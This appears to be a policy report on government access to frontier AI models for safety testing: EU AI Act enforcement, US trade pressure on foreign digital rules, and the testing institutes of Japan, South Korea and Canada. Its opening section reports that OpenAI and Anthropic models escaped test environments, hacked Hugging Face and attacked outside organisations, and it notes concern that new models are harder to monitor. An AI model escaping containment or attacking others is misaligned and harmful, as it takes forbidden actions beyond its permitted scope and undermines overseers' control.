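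The October requests concerned two incidents. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic had reported that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both incidents occurred in the companies' own tests, not in AISI's. On 9 October *KI-Angriffe* (2026), an article by the news agency dpa-AFX, reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Five days later, Virkkunen confirmed in a speech in Dublin that the AI Office had begun enforcing the rules.

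Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The office has not published its reasons, but its questions give some idea of what was missing. It wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

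The location of the victims matters legally as well as practically, because the Commission's claim to authority over the incidents depends partly on their effects in Europe. A company that volunteers documents has little reason to say where the victims were. If the Commission formally requests the information, a misleading answer can lead to a fine.

The Commission asked more questions in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting technically harder to monitor.

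On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests and was still assessing the answers. Stanciuc notes that neither company had immediately commented. Opening an investigation would not mean that either company had broken the law.

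Three groups that work on AI policy, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, want the Commission to go further. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they urged EU leaders to take every available step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed the letter.

### Tests and models that never leave the company

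Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers the summer's incidents. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes from a test as though the company had put it into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reproduces his remarks and the Commission's answer.

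An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the hack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

This makes sense as policy, because people in the EU need protection from an escaped agent whether or not its developer has started selling it, but it looks weaker as a reading of the law. Whether the Act applies mostly depends on whether a company has put a model on the market or into service, and a hack doesn't count as either. A judge could well side with Scannell.

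The Commission has a better argument if it relies on the company's wider duties. OpenAI and Anthropic were already selling systemic-risk models in Europe, and they must assess and reduce the risks of those models. If the model that escaped was a version of one on sale, or if the incident exposed a weakness in how the company contains all its models, the Commission could ask about that without claiming power over the test itself. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Developers must also notify the Commission once they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so the Act imposes at least one duty before launch.

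Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act, which suggests that the company took the law seriously. A careful company would notify the EU even if it was unsure whether the Act applied, so the notification doesn't prove that it did.

Models that a company uses but never sells pose a separate problem. In 2026 the leading developers all had stronger models in-house than the ones they sold, and used them to write code and do research. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) addresses a related case. When a developer builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model normally counts as being on the market. Purely internal uses are exempt if they are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights, but this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

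Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models, concludes from this that the Act covers most internal use at the leading companies. By the time employees rely on a model, it is usually part of a working system with tools and permissions. Apollo accepts one main exception, for models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. A developer could claim that it uses its in-house model only for AI research, but this would be harder to defend if the model also wrote code for products on sale.

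Apollo's reading seems plausible if a company's engineers in Dublin use the model. It is more doubtful if the model is used only in California, because the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the EU. No court has ruled on either situation.

The same limit applies to a model sold only outside the EU. The AI Office's best legal basis for demanding access to Mythos 5.1 would have been its twin, Fable 5.1, which Europeans could buy. If Anthropic had released only Mythos 5.1, the Commission would have had a much weaker legal case.

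The Commission's legal right to demand access is therefore weakest before launch, when testing is most useful. AISI has often had access to models at that stage without any legal right to it.

### Whether developers tell a regulator less

The earlier invented example shows why developers might be as wary of the AI Office as RUSI's analysts observed. The company gained $2 million from sharing, after subtracting $0.5 million for the risk that its disclosures would reach a regulator. If the tester is itself the regulator, and candid documents about a weak safeguard raise the chance of a $100 million fine by three percentage points, the disclosure cost rises to $3 million. Sharing would then lose the company $0.5 million, so it keeps quiet.

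But the regulator's power also makes silence risky. If keeping quiet carries a 1% chance of the same fine, sharing avoids an expected cost of $1 million, which brings the total back up to +$0.5 million. So a regulator's power can encourage or discourage sharing, depending on whether a company has more to fear from being candid or from being caught hiding something.

The public record fits the worry fairly well. Developers gave AISI unfinished safeguards and models at several stages of development, and they gave ENISA, which cannot fine them under the Act, their powerful hacking models. The AI Office judged that what they volunteered to it about the summer's incidents was not enough. But AISI also started earlier, has more experience of testing models before release, and belongs to a government with close ties to American security agencies. Any of these could explain part of the difference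 in what developers shared.

Mätzler, however, who saw the process from the developers' side, describes supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative. The Commission had been receiving information and holding technical discussions for a year, and the companies knew throughout that fines were coming. It is not yet clear whether they will be as forthcoming now that fines are possible. If the investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic open, other developers' lawyers will watch them closely.

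The Commission says it prefers dialogue to punishment, and it plans to intensify its compliance dialogues. If a company offers to fix a systemic risk during a formal dialogue, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter without a fine. This rewards candour only if companies believe the Commission will accept such offers, and it has not yet publicly accepted one.

The July regulation also offers some protection for secrets. Outside experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must check their security before appointing them. But a company that volunteers documents for a case against a competitor agrees that the competitor may get access to them under the regulation's rules. Usually only the competitor's outside lawyers and experts would see the full versions, though a cautious company might still prefer to wait for a formal request.

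Supporters of strict enforcement question the value of voluntary disclosure. The open letter to EU leaders complains that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims such as how much computing a model used. A regulator that relied on voluntary disclosure would also miss unreported incidents, and the Commission's scientific advisers have reportedly warned that there may be many.

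The AI Office has begun to look for information elsewhere. It has opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on these models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler. An engineer could tell the office which document to demand. It would still need people who can test a frontier model well, because without them a legal right to the weights is of little use.

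## American trade and diplomatic pressure against foreign AI rules

A government that fines an American AI company may face pressure from the US government as well as a legal challenge from the company. Since 2025 the Trump administration has threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules, put promises about those rules into trade deals, suspended a technology agreement and barred several Europeans from the United States. Most of these disputes were about social media, app stores and taxes, but they suggest how the US might respond if a country forced American developers to share their AI models.

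Resisting foreign rules is also part of the official job of CAISI, the US government's AI testing body. When the Commerce Department formed CAISI from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, the department told it to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure US dominance of international AI standards (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

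This puts CAISI in an awkward position with foreign safety bodies, because it is their natural partner for comparing test methods and results but also represents a government that wants fewer foreign rules. If a British colleague mentioned that the UK government was drafting a testing law, CAISI's staff would have an official reason to argue against it. The mandate clearly could apply to the EU's AI Office, but it doesn't obviously apply to AISI's voluntary tests, since AISI is not a regulator. No public evidence shows CAISI lobbying against a particular foreign request for a model.

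The heavier pressure has come from trade officials, the State Department and Trump himself.

| Target | What the US threatened | What it did | What the target changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Tariffs, and fees or restrictions on European companies | Announced a trade investigation in July 2026 | Ruled out one kind of internet fee and agreed to talks, but kept fining US companies |
| Canada | A new tariff | Broke off trade talks for about two days | Dropped its digital services tax |
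| United Kingdom | No specific public threat | Suspended a technology agreement in December 2025 | Nothing in its digital tax or online safety law |
| South Korea | A 25% tariff on its goods | Settled for 15% in a wider deal | Promised not to discriminate against US companies in digital policy |
| Individual Europeans | More visa bans | Barred five people | Nothing in the law at issue |

### Tariff threats against the EU

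The administration's main legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It lets the US Trade Representative act against a foreign practice that is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens American commerce, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Trade Representative must first investigate and consult the foreign government, and can then impose tariffs, fees or other restrictions on goods or services. Trump came to rely on Section 301 after the Supreme Court ruled that his near-global tariffs of 2025 exceeded his authority, DW reported.

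A tariff can cost far more than the fine that provoked it. The EU sold the United States about €530 billion of goods in 2024. If trade stayed the same, an extra tariff of one percentage point on all of them would come to €5.3 billion a year, about six times the €890 million that the European Commission fined Google in July 2026. American importers would pay the tariff and could pass only part of it back to European exporters, so Europe's loss would be smaller. But much of that loss would fall on carmakers and drug companies that are not involved in the Google dispute, and they would complain to their governments.

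US officials object most to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can treat competitors, and its Digital Services Act, which covers online content. In a February 2025 memorandum, Trump told agencies to examine such rules. Two months later the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, its first fines under the Digital Markets Act, according to The Next Web's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026).

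That summer the two sides reached a trade deal at Turnberry, Trump's golf resort in Scotland. In the joint statement that followed, they promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed it would not introduce network usage fees, which would have made large websites pay telephone companies for carrying their traffic. The EU did not agree to change either law.

The threats continued in September 2025, when Trump raised the possibility of a Section 301 case over a $3.5 billion antitrust fine on Google (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). In December the Trade Representative's office named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in the United States, including SAP, DHL and Mistral AI (Accounting Today, *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). Mistral, a French company, is one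 of the few European developers of large general-purpose models, so a dispute over app stores and taxes could have hurt Europe's own AI industry. The office also said it would treat other countries similarly if they pursued an "EU-style strategy", LexisNexis reported.

American pressure had at least got the Commission to discuss the Digital Markets Act with the US government by April 2026. Jamieson Greer, the Trade Representative, said these talks were happening "really for the first time ever", according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026).

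US pressure did not stop the European Commission from fining American technology companies. On 21 July, The Next Web reported that a group of US lawmakers had asked Trump to open a Section 301 trade case. The Commission fined Google on 23 July, and Trump announced an investigation the next day (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He said the EU would pay a "very big price" and that he wanted the fines on American technology companies "entirely reversed" (Ingham, 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*).

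It is unclear whether the Trade Representative ever formally opened that case. The EU has faced new American tariffs since, but for other stated reasons. That same week, Trump announced duties of at least 10% on about 60 trading partners, based on findings about forced labour. In November the administration proposed more tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, over excess manufacturing capacity (Stan, 2026, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*). Counting either set as punishment for digital rules would exaggerate what the US government has done so far, although officials could still offer to lower such tariffs in return for changes to those rules.

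### Canada gave way and Britain didn't

Canada is the clearest case of a country dropping a digital measure under American pressure. It had passed a 3% tax on the revenue that large digital companies earned from Canadian users, and the first payments, covering revenue since 2022, were due on 30 June 2025. Because of the tax, Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June and said he would set a new tariff on Canada within a week. On 29 June Canada announced it would drop the tax, and the talks resumed.

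The timing leaves little doubt about the cause. Canada sent about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, so its alternatives to a deal were poor. But the concession led only to more negotiation, and about a month later Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%.

Britain kept its digital services tax, a 2% levy that raises roughly £800 million a year. When the two countries announced a trade deal in May 2025, US officials called the tax discriminatory and said it "should be removed promptly" (USTR's *Fact Sheet*). The two governments nevertheless signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing, during Trump's state visit that September.

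Part of the memorandum was about AI testing. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) describes plans for CAISI and AISI to exchange staff, develop ways to measure AI models and improve their understanding of the most advanced ones. The governments also agreed to promote "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought this phrase could influence future British law. But the memorandum did not forbid Britain from requiring companies to submit their models for testing.

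The US government suspended its tech deal with Britain in December 2025. American officials were frustrated by Britain's online safety rules, digital tax and food standards, according to a New York Times report cited by ThePrint. City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move* quotes a British official calling the suspension "hardball negotiating". Another British official told the Financial Times that the digital tax was not the main issue, China Daily reported. It is hard to say how much each complaint mattered.

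British ministers insisted they would not negotiate away digital regulation or the tax. The public record doesn't make clear whether the deal has resumed. The suspension doesn't seem to have damaged AISI's access to models, though. According to the British government, AISI was still getting early access from all three leading American developers in July 2026, and its trouble that September came from a separate White House request. The memorandum had covered AISI's cooperation with CAISI, not developers' decisions about sharing models.

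### Promises in the deals with South Korea and Japan

In November 2025, South Korea promised in writing that American companies would not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers in its digital services policy. The concession was part of a deal that also covered tariffs and $350 billion of Korean investment in the United States. ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants a tougher line on foreign digital rules, cites the promise as a sign that the administration takes the issue seriously (ITIF 2026).

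The promise doesn't mention AI testing, and South Korea's AI law took effect two months later. But American companies and officials can cite the promise when they object to a new rule. Suppose South Korea required a safety test for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing. The rule would apply to Korean developers too, but if only American models exceeded the threshold, Washington could call it discriminatory or an unnecessary barrier. Seoul would then have to defend its law while worrying about tariffs on its cars.

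The Korea Times (2026) reported that in April 2026, after the promise, Greer was still seeking "outcomes" on digital rules from South Korea, Australia and the EU. USTR's official list, *Section 301 Investigations*, also included a petition about South Korea's treatment of Coupang, an American-listed online retailer that does most of its business there.

The technology agreements that the US signed with Japan and South Korea in October 2025 were friendlier. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) describes a plan to "refocus" CAISI's partnership with Japan's AI Safety Institute on measurement and standards. The text published by the Cabinet Office of Japan (2025) also commits the two countries to promote exports of their AI models and to try to harmonise their practices. This could help Japanese testers by giving them a regular American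 partner. It also encourages Japan to develop its approach to AI with the US government, which makes a separate legal demand for access less likely.

### Visa bans

In December 2025, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, less than three weeks after the Commission fined the social network X under the Digital Services Act. The best known was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner whom a US official called the "mastermind" of that law, Euronews (2025) reported. The others ran organisations that campaign against online hate or disinformation. One of these, the German group HateAid, had an official role in flagging illegal content under the law, according to DW.

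Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five Europeans under visa bans of pressing American platforms to censor American views. His complaint was about speech, though one of the five, Breton, had also overseen the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. Breton called the ban a "witch hunt". The State Department warned that it could ban more people if others did "not reverse course" (TechRepublic's *US Imposes Visa Bans on Five Europeans*).

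The EU did not change the Digital Services Act in response. A visa ban puts little pressure on an institution like the Commission, which can replace an official who can't travel, but it could put more on individuals. Someone who tests AI for a living may want to attend meetings or later work in San Francisco, and would have more to lose than a retired commissioner. The US government is not known to have barred a foreign official for testing a model or asking for access to one.

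### Who delayed the AI Act

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone parts of the AI Act, and EU lawmakers adopted the final changes on 29 June 2026. The US government spent much of that period attacking European technology rules, but the timing alone does not prove that US pressure caused the changes.

The main delay concerned "high-risk" systems, such as software for analysing CVs, marking exams or assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The deadline for many of them moved from August 2026 to December 2027, according to BISI's *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot*. The rules for general-purpose models were on a separate timetable, and the Commission's powers over frontier models took effect in August 2026 as planned. The law firm DLA Piper notes that the package also strengthened the AI Office.

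The EU's changes are hard to reconcile with the idea that Washington dictated them. The delay the EU adopted helped American companies that sell high-risk software, but it also helped many European banks, employers and manufacturers. Anthropic and OpenAI would have gained more from a delay to the rules on frontier models. The same package also banned apps that create fake nude images, after a scandal involving xAI's chatbot, Grok.

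Europe also had strong reasons of its own for the delay. Companies needed technical standards to show that their high-risk systems complied, and the standards weren't ready, as the law firm Cooley explains. Another firm, Taylor Wessing (2026), also cites unclear governance and higher compliance costs than expected. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The day before the Commission published its proposal, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, backed a delay to the high-risk rules.

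The best evidence for American influence is a November 2025 Financial Times report in which a senior EU official said Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the AI Act and other digital rules. The threat of a trade war may also have made European leaders more willing to listen to their own companies. American pressure may therefore have contributed to the delay, but the missing standards and the demands from European industry and governments would probably have caused it anyway.

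### Whether the rules are unfair to American companies

American critics focus mainly on the rules' effects. They argue that a size threshold high enough to spare nearly every European company can single out American companies without naming them. CNBC reported in April 2026 that EU fines on large technology companies had passed $7 billion in two years. The lawmakers who wrote to Trump in July called the rules a de facto tax on American success and argued that they help Chinese rivals.

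The point has some merit. Five of the first seven companies that the Commission placed under the Digital Markets Act were Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Digital services taxes can also fall mainly on American companies. Britain's applies only to groups with worldwide digital revenue above £500 million, as Ingham notes, and few British companies are that large. Even a rule with a good purpose can cause harm. Apple says the Digital Markets Act forces it to make design changes that could weaken its users' privacy.

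The Commission replies that its laws apply equally to every company in the EU's market, wherever it is based, and that regulating its own economy is a sovereign right. The Digital Markets Act also covers ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, so China's technology giants have not had the "complete pass" Trump complained of. Some American companies benefit from the law. Luther Lowe of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, called the December threat a "betrayal" of smaller technology companies, because the Act helps them compete with the giants.

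Any law about the dangers of frontier models will affect mostly American companies because they build most of them, so that effect alone doesn't show that the law is aimed at them. A better test is whether a European company of the same size, doing the same thing, would have the same duties. The AI Act does well on this test because its computing threshold for systemic risk applies regardless of who built the model.

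The US directive of June 2026 on Anthropic's models would fail the same test, because it explicitly restricted people by nationality. Two days after it took effect, the Commission warned that such controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026)). US officials could answer that trade agreements usually make exceptions for national security. The Commerce Department withdrew the directive 16 days after the warning, following concessions from Anthropic. There is no public evidence that the Commission's warning made a difference.

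### Pressure on AI testing itself

Far fewer known cases concern AI safety rules or tests. In April 2025, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft code of practice for general-purpose models, Bloomberg reported. The Commission published the code that July anyway.

The September 2026 request to keep new models from AISI is the clearest case of US pressure against a foreign safety body. Trump had said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). But the White House is not known to have threatened Britain with tariffs or visa bans over AISI. It didn't need to, because Britain had no legal right to the models and officials only had to persuade two American companies. They could do that without an investigation or consulting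 London.

The same approach would work less well against the EU's AI Office, because the EU could fine a company that refused a formal demand from the office in order to please the White House. US officials would then have to issue a binding export order or pressure the EU itself, perhaps with trade threats like those of the past two years.

The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that the Commission was reportedly preparing in December 2026 could be the first real test. Trump responded to the Google fine in one day. He might care less about a request for documents, which requires little of a company, or about Anthropic, which his administration is still fighting in court. A demand for a model's weights would be more provocative, because US officials could treat it as a threat to national security as well as a burden on business.

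A new Section 301 case would take months, according to Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*. The Commission could finish evaluating a model in that time if the company cooperated, so the threat of a case is likely to matter most before the Commission demands access, while officials are still deciding whether access is worth a trade dispute.

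## Japan, South Korea and Canada: access by agreement

A government that wants to avoid a legal or trade fight with the United States can try to reach agreements with American developers. Japan, South Korea and Canada have mostly done this. Each set up a safety body in 2024 but didn't give it the power to demand access to a model. Their governments have since announced memoranda, partnerships and promises, but a partnership may not include a right to access a model. No public evidence shows that any of the three bodies has tested a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google before its release.

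There is no public record of the safety bodies in Japan, South Korea or Canada asking for an unreleased model, and safety bodies sometimes keep their tests secret, so the companies may not have refused them access.

### Japan's law and its small institute

Japan's AI Act took full effect on 1 September 2025. Its main purpose is to promote AI. It tells companies to cooperate with government policy but has no fines for those that don't. Article 16 comes closest to an investigative power, because it lets the government study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and then give companies guidance or advice. Japan's AI Safety Institute plans to give technical support to such studies, on subjects like deepfakes and copyright, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026).

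If a Japanese official cited this law and asked OpenAI for an unreleased model, OpenAI could decline without risking a penalty. Japanese companies often follow a ministry's informal guidance because they will need its goodwill later. An American developer with growing sales in Japan may feel some of that pressure too, but probably not enough to make it hand over a model it wants to keep secret.

The institute is also small, with about 30 staff in March 2026, including part-timers. By its own count, AISI had about 200, and CAISI and the EU's AI Office had about 60 each. The Japanese government decided in December 2025 to roughly double the institute's staff, but AI specialists are scarce and civil-service rules limit what it can pay them.

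The Japan AI Safety Institute's structure may be a bigger obstacle to getting models. The institute calls itself a "virtual organization". Twelve ministries and agencies and five research organisations help run or support it, and its staff must follow several different information-handling policies. A developer that lends out an unreleased model wants to know exactly who can see it, and that is easier to establish with a single laboratory.

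### What Japan's agreements contain

The Japan AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. According to the institute's official summary, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), the two sides agreed to exchange information and best practices on how companies evaluate a model's capabilities, limits and risks. The institute's memorandum with OpenAI, signed on 29 May 2026, is even looser. It aims to "explore opportunities for cooperation" on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity, and the two sides agreed to exchange views and keep talking (Japan AI Safety Institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026)).

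Neither summary mentions access to a model, before or after release. The full texts might mention it, but a government that had secured early access would have had good reason to announce it. The institute has not announced a similar memorandum with Google.

These agreements still have some value. If Anthropic explains how it measures whether a model can help with a cyberattack, Japanese testers can design better tests of their own. But outsiders could not easily tell whether either side had broken such an agreement, while a promise to provide each new model two weeks before launch would be much easier to check.

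Most of the institute's published work is on testing methods. It has written guides to evaluation and to red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and in September 2025 it released a free testing tool with its source code. It has also run joint tests with other countries' institutes, including one on how models behave in different languages, and took part in a red-teaming challenge in Singapore.

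In its March report, the institute listed in-house evaluation of frontier models as future work. It planned to start building an environment for third-party testing and later use it to study how people could misuse frontier models. It also noted that the British and American institutes evaluate models together with companies, and concluded that Japan "needs to explore" such cooperation. The report is the best evidence that Japan did not yet have pre-release access, and it suggests that the institute wasn't ready to make much use of such access.

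A developer is less willing to share its model with a tester that lacks capacity. In the earlier invented example, the developer gained a net $2 million from sharing, after counting the tester's help as worth $4 million. If a less experienced tester's help were worth only $1 million, the developer would lose $1 million by sharing, so it would refuse even if US officials had no objection.

### Japan's plans after Mythos

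The Japanese government issued a second AI Basic Plan on 14 July 2026, less than seven months after the first. Officials drafted it with models such as Anthropic's Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*.

*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) gives the institute the more ambitious job of evaluating highly capable frontier models "proactively" to prevent threats to national security, and of assessing how good they are at hacking. The Japanese government also promised to recruit more technical staff, build test environments and set up a way for ministries to act on the results.

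The plan does not explain how the institute will get the models. It refers to cooperation with developers, and most of its measures for companies are voluntary. But the government has committed to reviewing the AI Act in response to frontier models, so it could in principle add a duty to share them. Japan's 2025 technology agreement with the United States makes that less likely. The plan also aims to gain more "negotiating power" from Japan's place in the computing supply chain.

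In autumn 2026 a wave of data breaches hit Japanese companies and government agencies. On 6 November, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government announced a 10 billion yen ($63 million) emergency package (ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026)). The package included a "top gun" team of cybersecurity experts under the economy ministry, which is to work with AI developers in friendly countries.

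That week, iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* also reported that the government wanted American AI companies to tell it early about software flaws that their models had found but nobody had publicly disclosed. If a model found a flaw in a program that a Japanese bank used, for example, the bank could take precautions before a patch was ready.

A developer may be more willing to share its findings than the model itself. Sharing findings lets it keep the model on its own machines and creates no extra login for anyone to steal. An export order that covered only the model might not apply to the findings, depending on its wording.

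The findings carry their own risk, because attackers could use a list of unpatched flaws to choose targets. American officials might object to sharing some of them, since intelligence agencies can also use such flaws. Japan would learn only about flaws in software the developer had chosen to examine, which might not include the software that runs a Japanese railway. The findings would also not help Japan's institute judge whether the model's safeguards work.

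There was no public sign by early December that American companies had agreed to the request. Google has offered Japan early access to a model, but for cyber defence rather than safety testing. Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* reports that Google Cloud will give government agencies, financial institutions and operators of critical infrastructure early use of Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, a model with enhanced cybersecurity abilities, along with a tool that finds and repairs flaws in code.

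### South Korea's law

South Korea has a stricter law than Japan. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users. The act's safety duties cover models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Developers don't usually publish how much computation they use for training, but their largest models of 2026 have probably passed the Korean threshold.

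A company above the threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, have a system for handling safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry therefore has a right to some safety documents but no general right of access to the model. South Korea's AI Safety Institute can research risks and develop tests, but the Act does not let it order a company to undergo them.

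If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand materials, inspect a company's premises and order the company to correct the problem. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, though the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The maximum fine is 1% of the $2 million that the testing delay cost the developer in the invented example. The fine gives a company little reason to comply, but the company might still do so to protect its reputation or its relationship with Korean customers.

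The Act also requires some foreign companies without a Korean office to appoint a local representative, for example if they average at least a million Korean users a day. Officials can send questions to the representative, who must also submit the company's safety results. The requirement matters less for the leading American developers, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all have offices in South Korea.

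The law has not deterred the companies. ZDNet Korea reported that Choi Ki-young, Anthropic's head in South Korea, cited it as one reason for opening an office there. Chris Ciauri, who runs Anthropic's international business, said that the company and the Korean government had a "shared philosophy" on safety (Nam, 2026, *Anthropic opens Seoul office to expand ties with Korean AI ecosystem*). Executives launching a business would say such things anyway, but this law is also easy for them to praise because it requires so little of them.

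### South Korea joins Project Glasswing and loses access

South Korea came closer than Japan to using one of Anthropic's restricted models. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing on 2 June 2026, the new members reportedly included Samsung Electronics, the chipmaker SK hynix, the telephone company SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA). KISA is a public cybersecurity agency, not the country's AI safety body, so it joined for defence rather than testing.

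About ten days later, the US directive on foreign access cut them off. The members had barely begun to use the model, according to the Korean newspaper Financial News. The science ministry said it was still establishing the facts, and a group led by the presidential National Security Office discussed a response. South Korea had no agreement it could enforce against Anthropic, and Anthropic could not have overruled the Commerce Department.

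The directive may not fully explain why the Korean members lost access. It did not cover the older Mythos Preview, the model in use when they joined, and Anthropic has not explained why they apparently lost access to that too.

Anthropic opened its Seoul office on 17 June, during the shutdown. Tom Brown, a co-founder, had been due to attend but instead went to Washington for talks with the US government. According to ZDNet Korea, Ciauri told reporters that the block was temporary and that he was confident of a solution within days. He added that cooperation continued through Anthropic's existing models, and that many organisations were using Claude Opus 4.8 to find and repair flaws. Opus 4.8 gave defenders a real but weaker alternative.

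According to Nam, the Washington Post then reported that the American restrictions were linked to concerns about a Korean telecom operator's alleged ties to China. Amazon's report on Fable 5's safeguards prompted the directive, but US officials could have had more than one concern. If the Post was right, their distrust of one company affected access for every foreign user. A government that wants its companies to have restricted models may therefore need to convince both US officials and Anthropic that those companies are secure.

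The science ministry announced a memorandum with Anthropic in the same week as the office opening. South Korea's institute and the company agreed to cooperate on safety evaluations of models and autonomous agents, DigitalToday (2026) reported. The ministry also wants to assess how people could misuse models in Korean, and to work with Anthropic to find vulnerabilities, including in the financial sector. South Korea already had cooperation arrangements with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the chip designer Nvidia.

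This memorandum is more specific than Japan's because it covers evaluating models as well as exchanging methods. But the ministry's announcement did not specify which models or versions the institute would receive, or whether it would receive them before launch. The institute could do everything in the announcement with models already on sale. The timing also shows how little such a memorandum can guarantee, since Anthropic signed it while unable to supply its two newest models to anyone.

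Korean testers can find gaps that a tester in London is unlikely to notice. For example, a filter that blocks a dangerous request in English may miss the same request in Korean slang. A developer would benefit most from learning this before launch. But the institute can also find such gaps with an ordinary account after release, so its language skills don't oblige the developer to give it early access.

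South Korea's institute has joined in exercises with other countries' institutes, as Japan's has, but nothing published shows it testing an unreleased American model.

Commerce lifted the directive on 30 June, but Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations. On 31 August, Ha Jung-woo, the new vice chairman of South Korea's presidential AI council, warned that export controls on the best models could return at any time and argued that the country needed to keep its own ability to build frontier models (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). The next day, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations, without a new export order. The Korean members may since have applied for Mythos 5.2, but nobody has announced that they got it.

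### Canada has an institute but no general AI law

Canada has no general AI statute. Its government proposed one, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, in 2022, but the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The Canadian AI Safety Institute therefore has no legal power to demand documents or models from developers.

The institute mostly organises and funds research. The government gave it C$50 million over five years, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). Academics receive part of the money through a research organisation, CIFAR, and the National Research Council runs projects that the government chooses. Thirteen of those projects, on subjects such as deepfakes and autonomous agents, had begun by the time of the note.

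The institute also contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to joint tests of how models perform in different languages. It agreed a C$1 million partnership with AISI on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The only developer agreement in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's note is a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian company. The institute is not publicly known to have a similar agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

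When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met the company within about a week. He praised its decision to give the model to defenders first and called the talks "constructive" and "ongoing" (Global News' *Canada’s AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is ‘responsible’* (2026)). He announced no access for the government or the institute.

### What Canada got from OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge

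Canada obtained more from OpenAI after a mass killing. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over discussions of gun violence, but had not told the police. The attacker then opened a second account.

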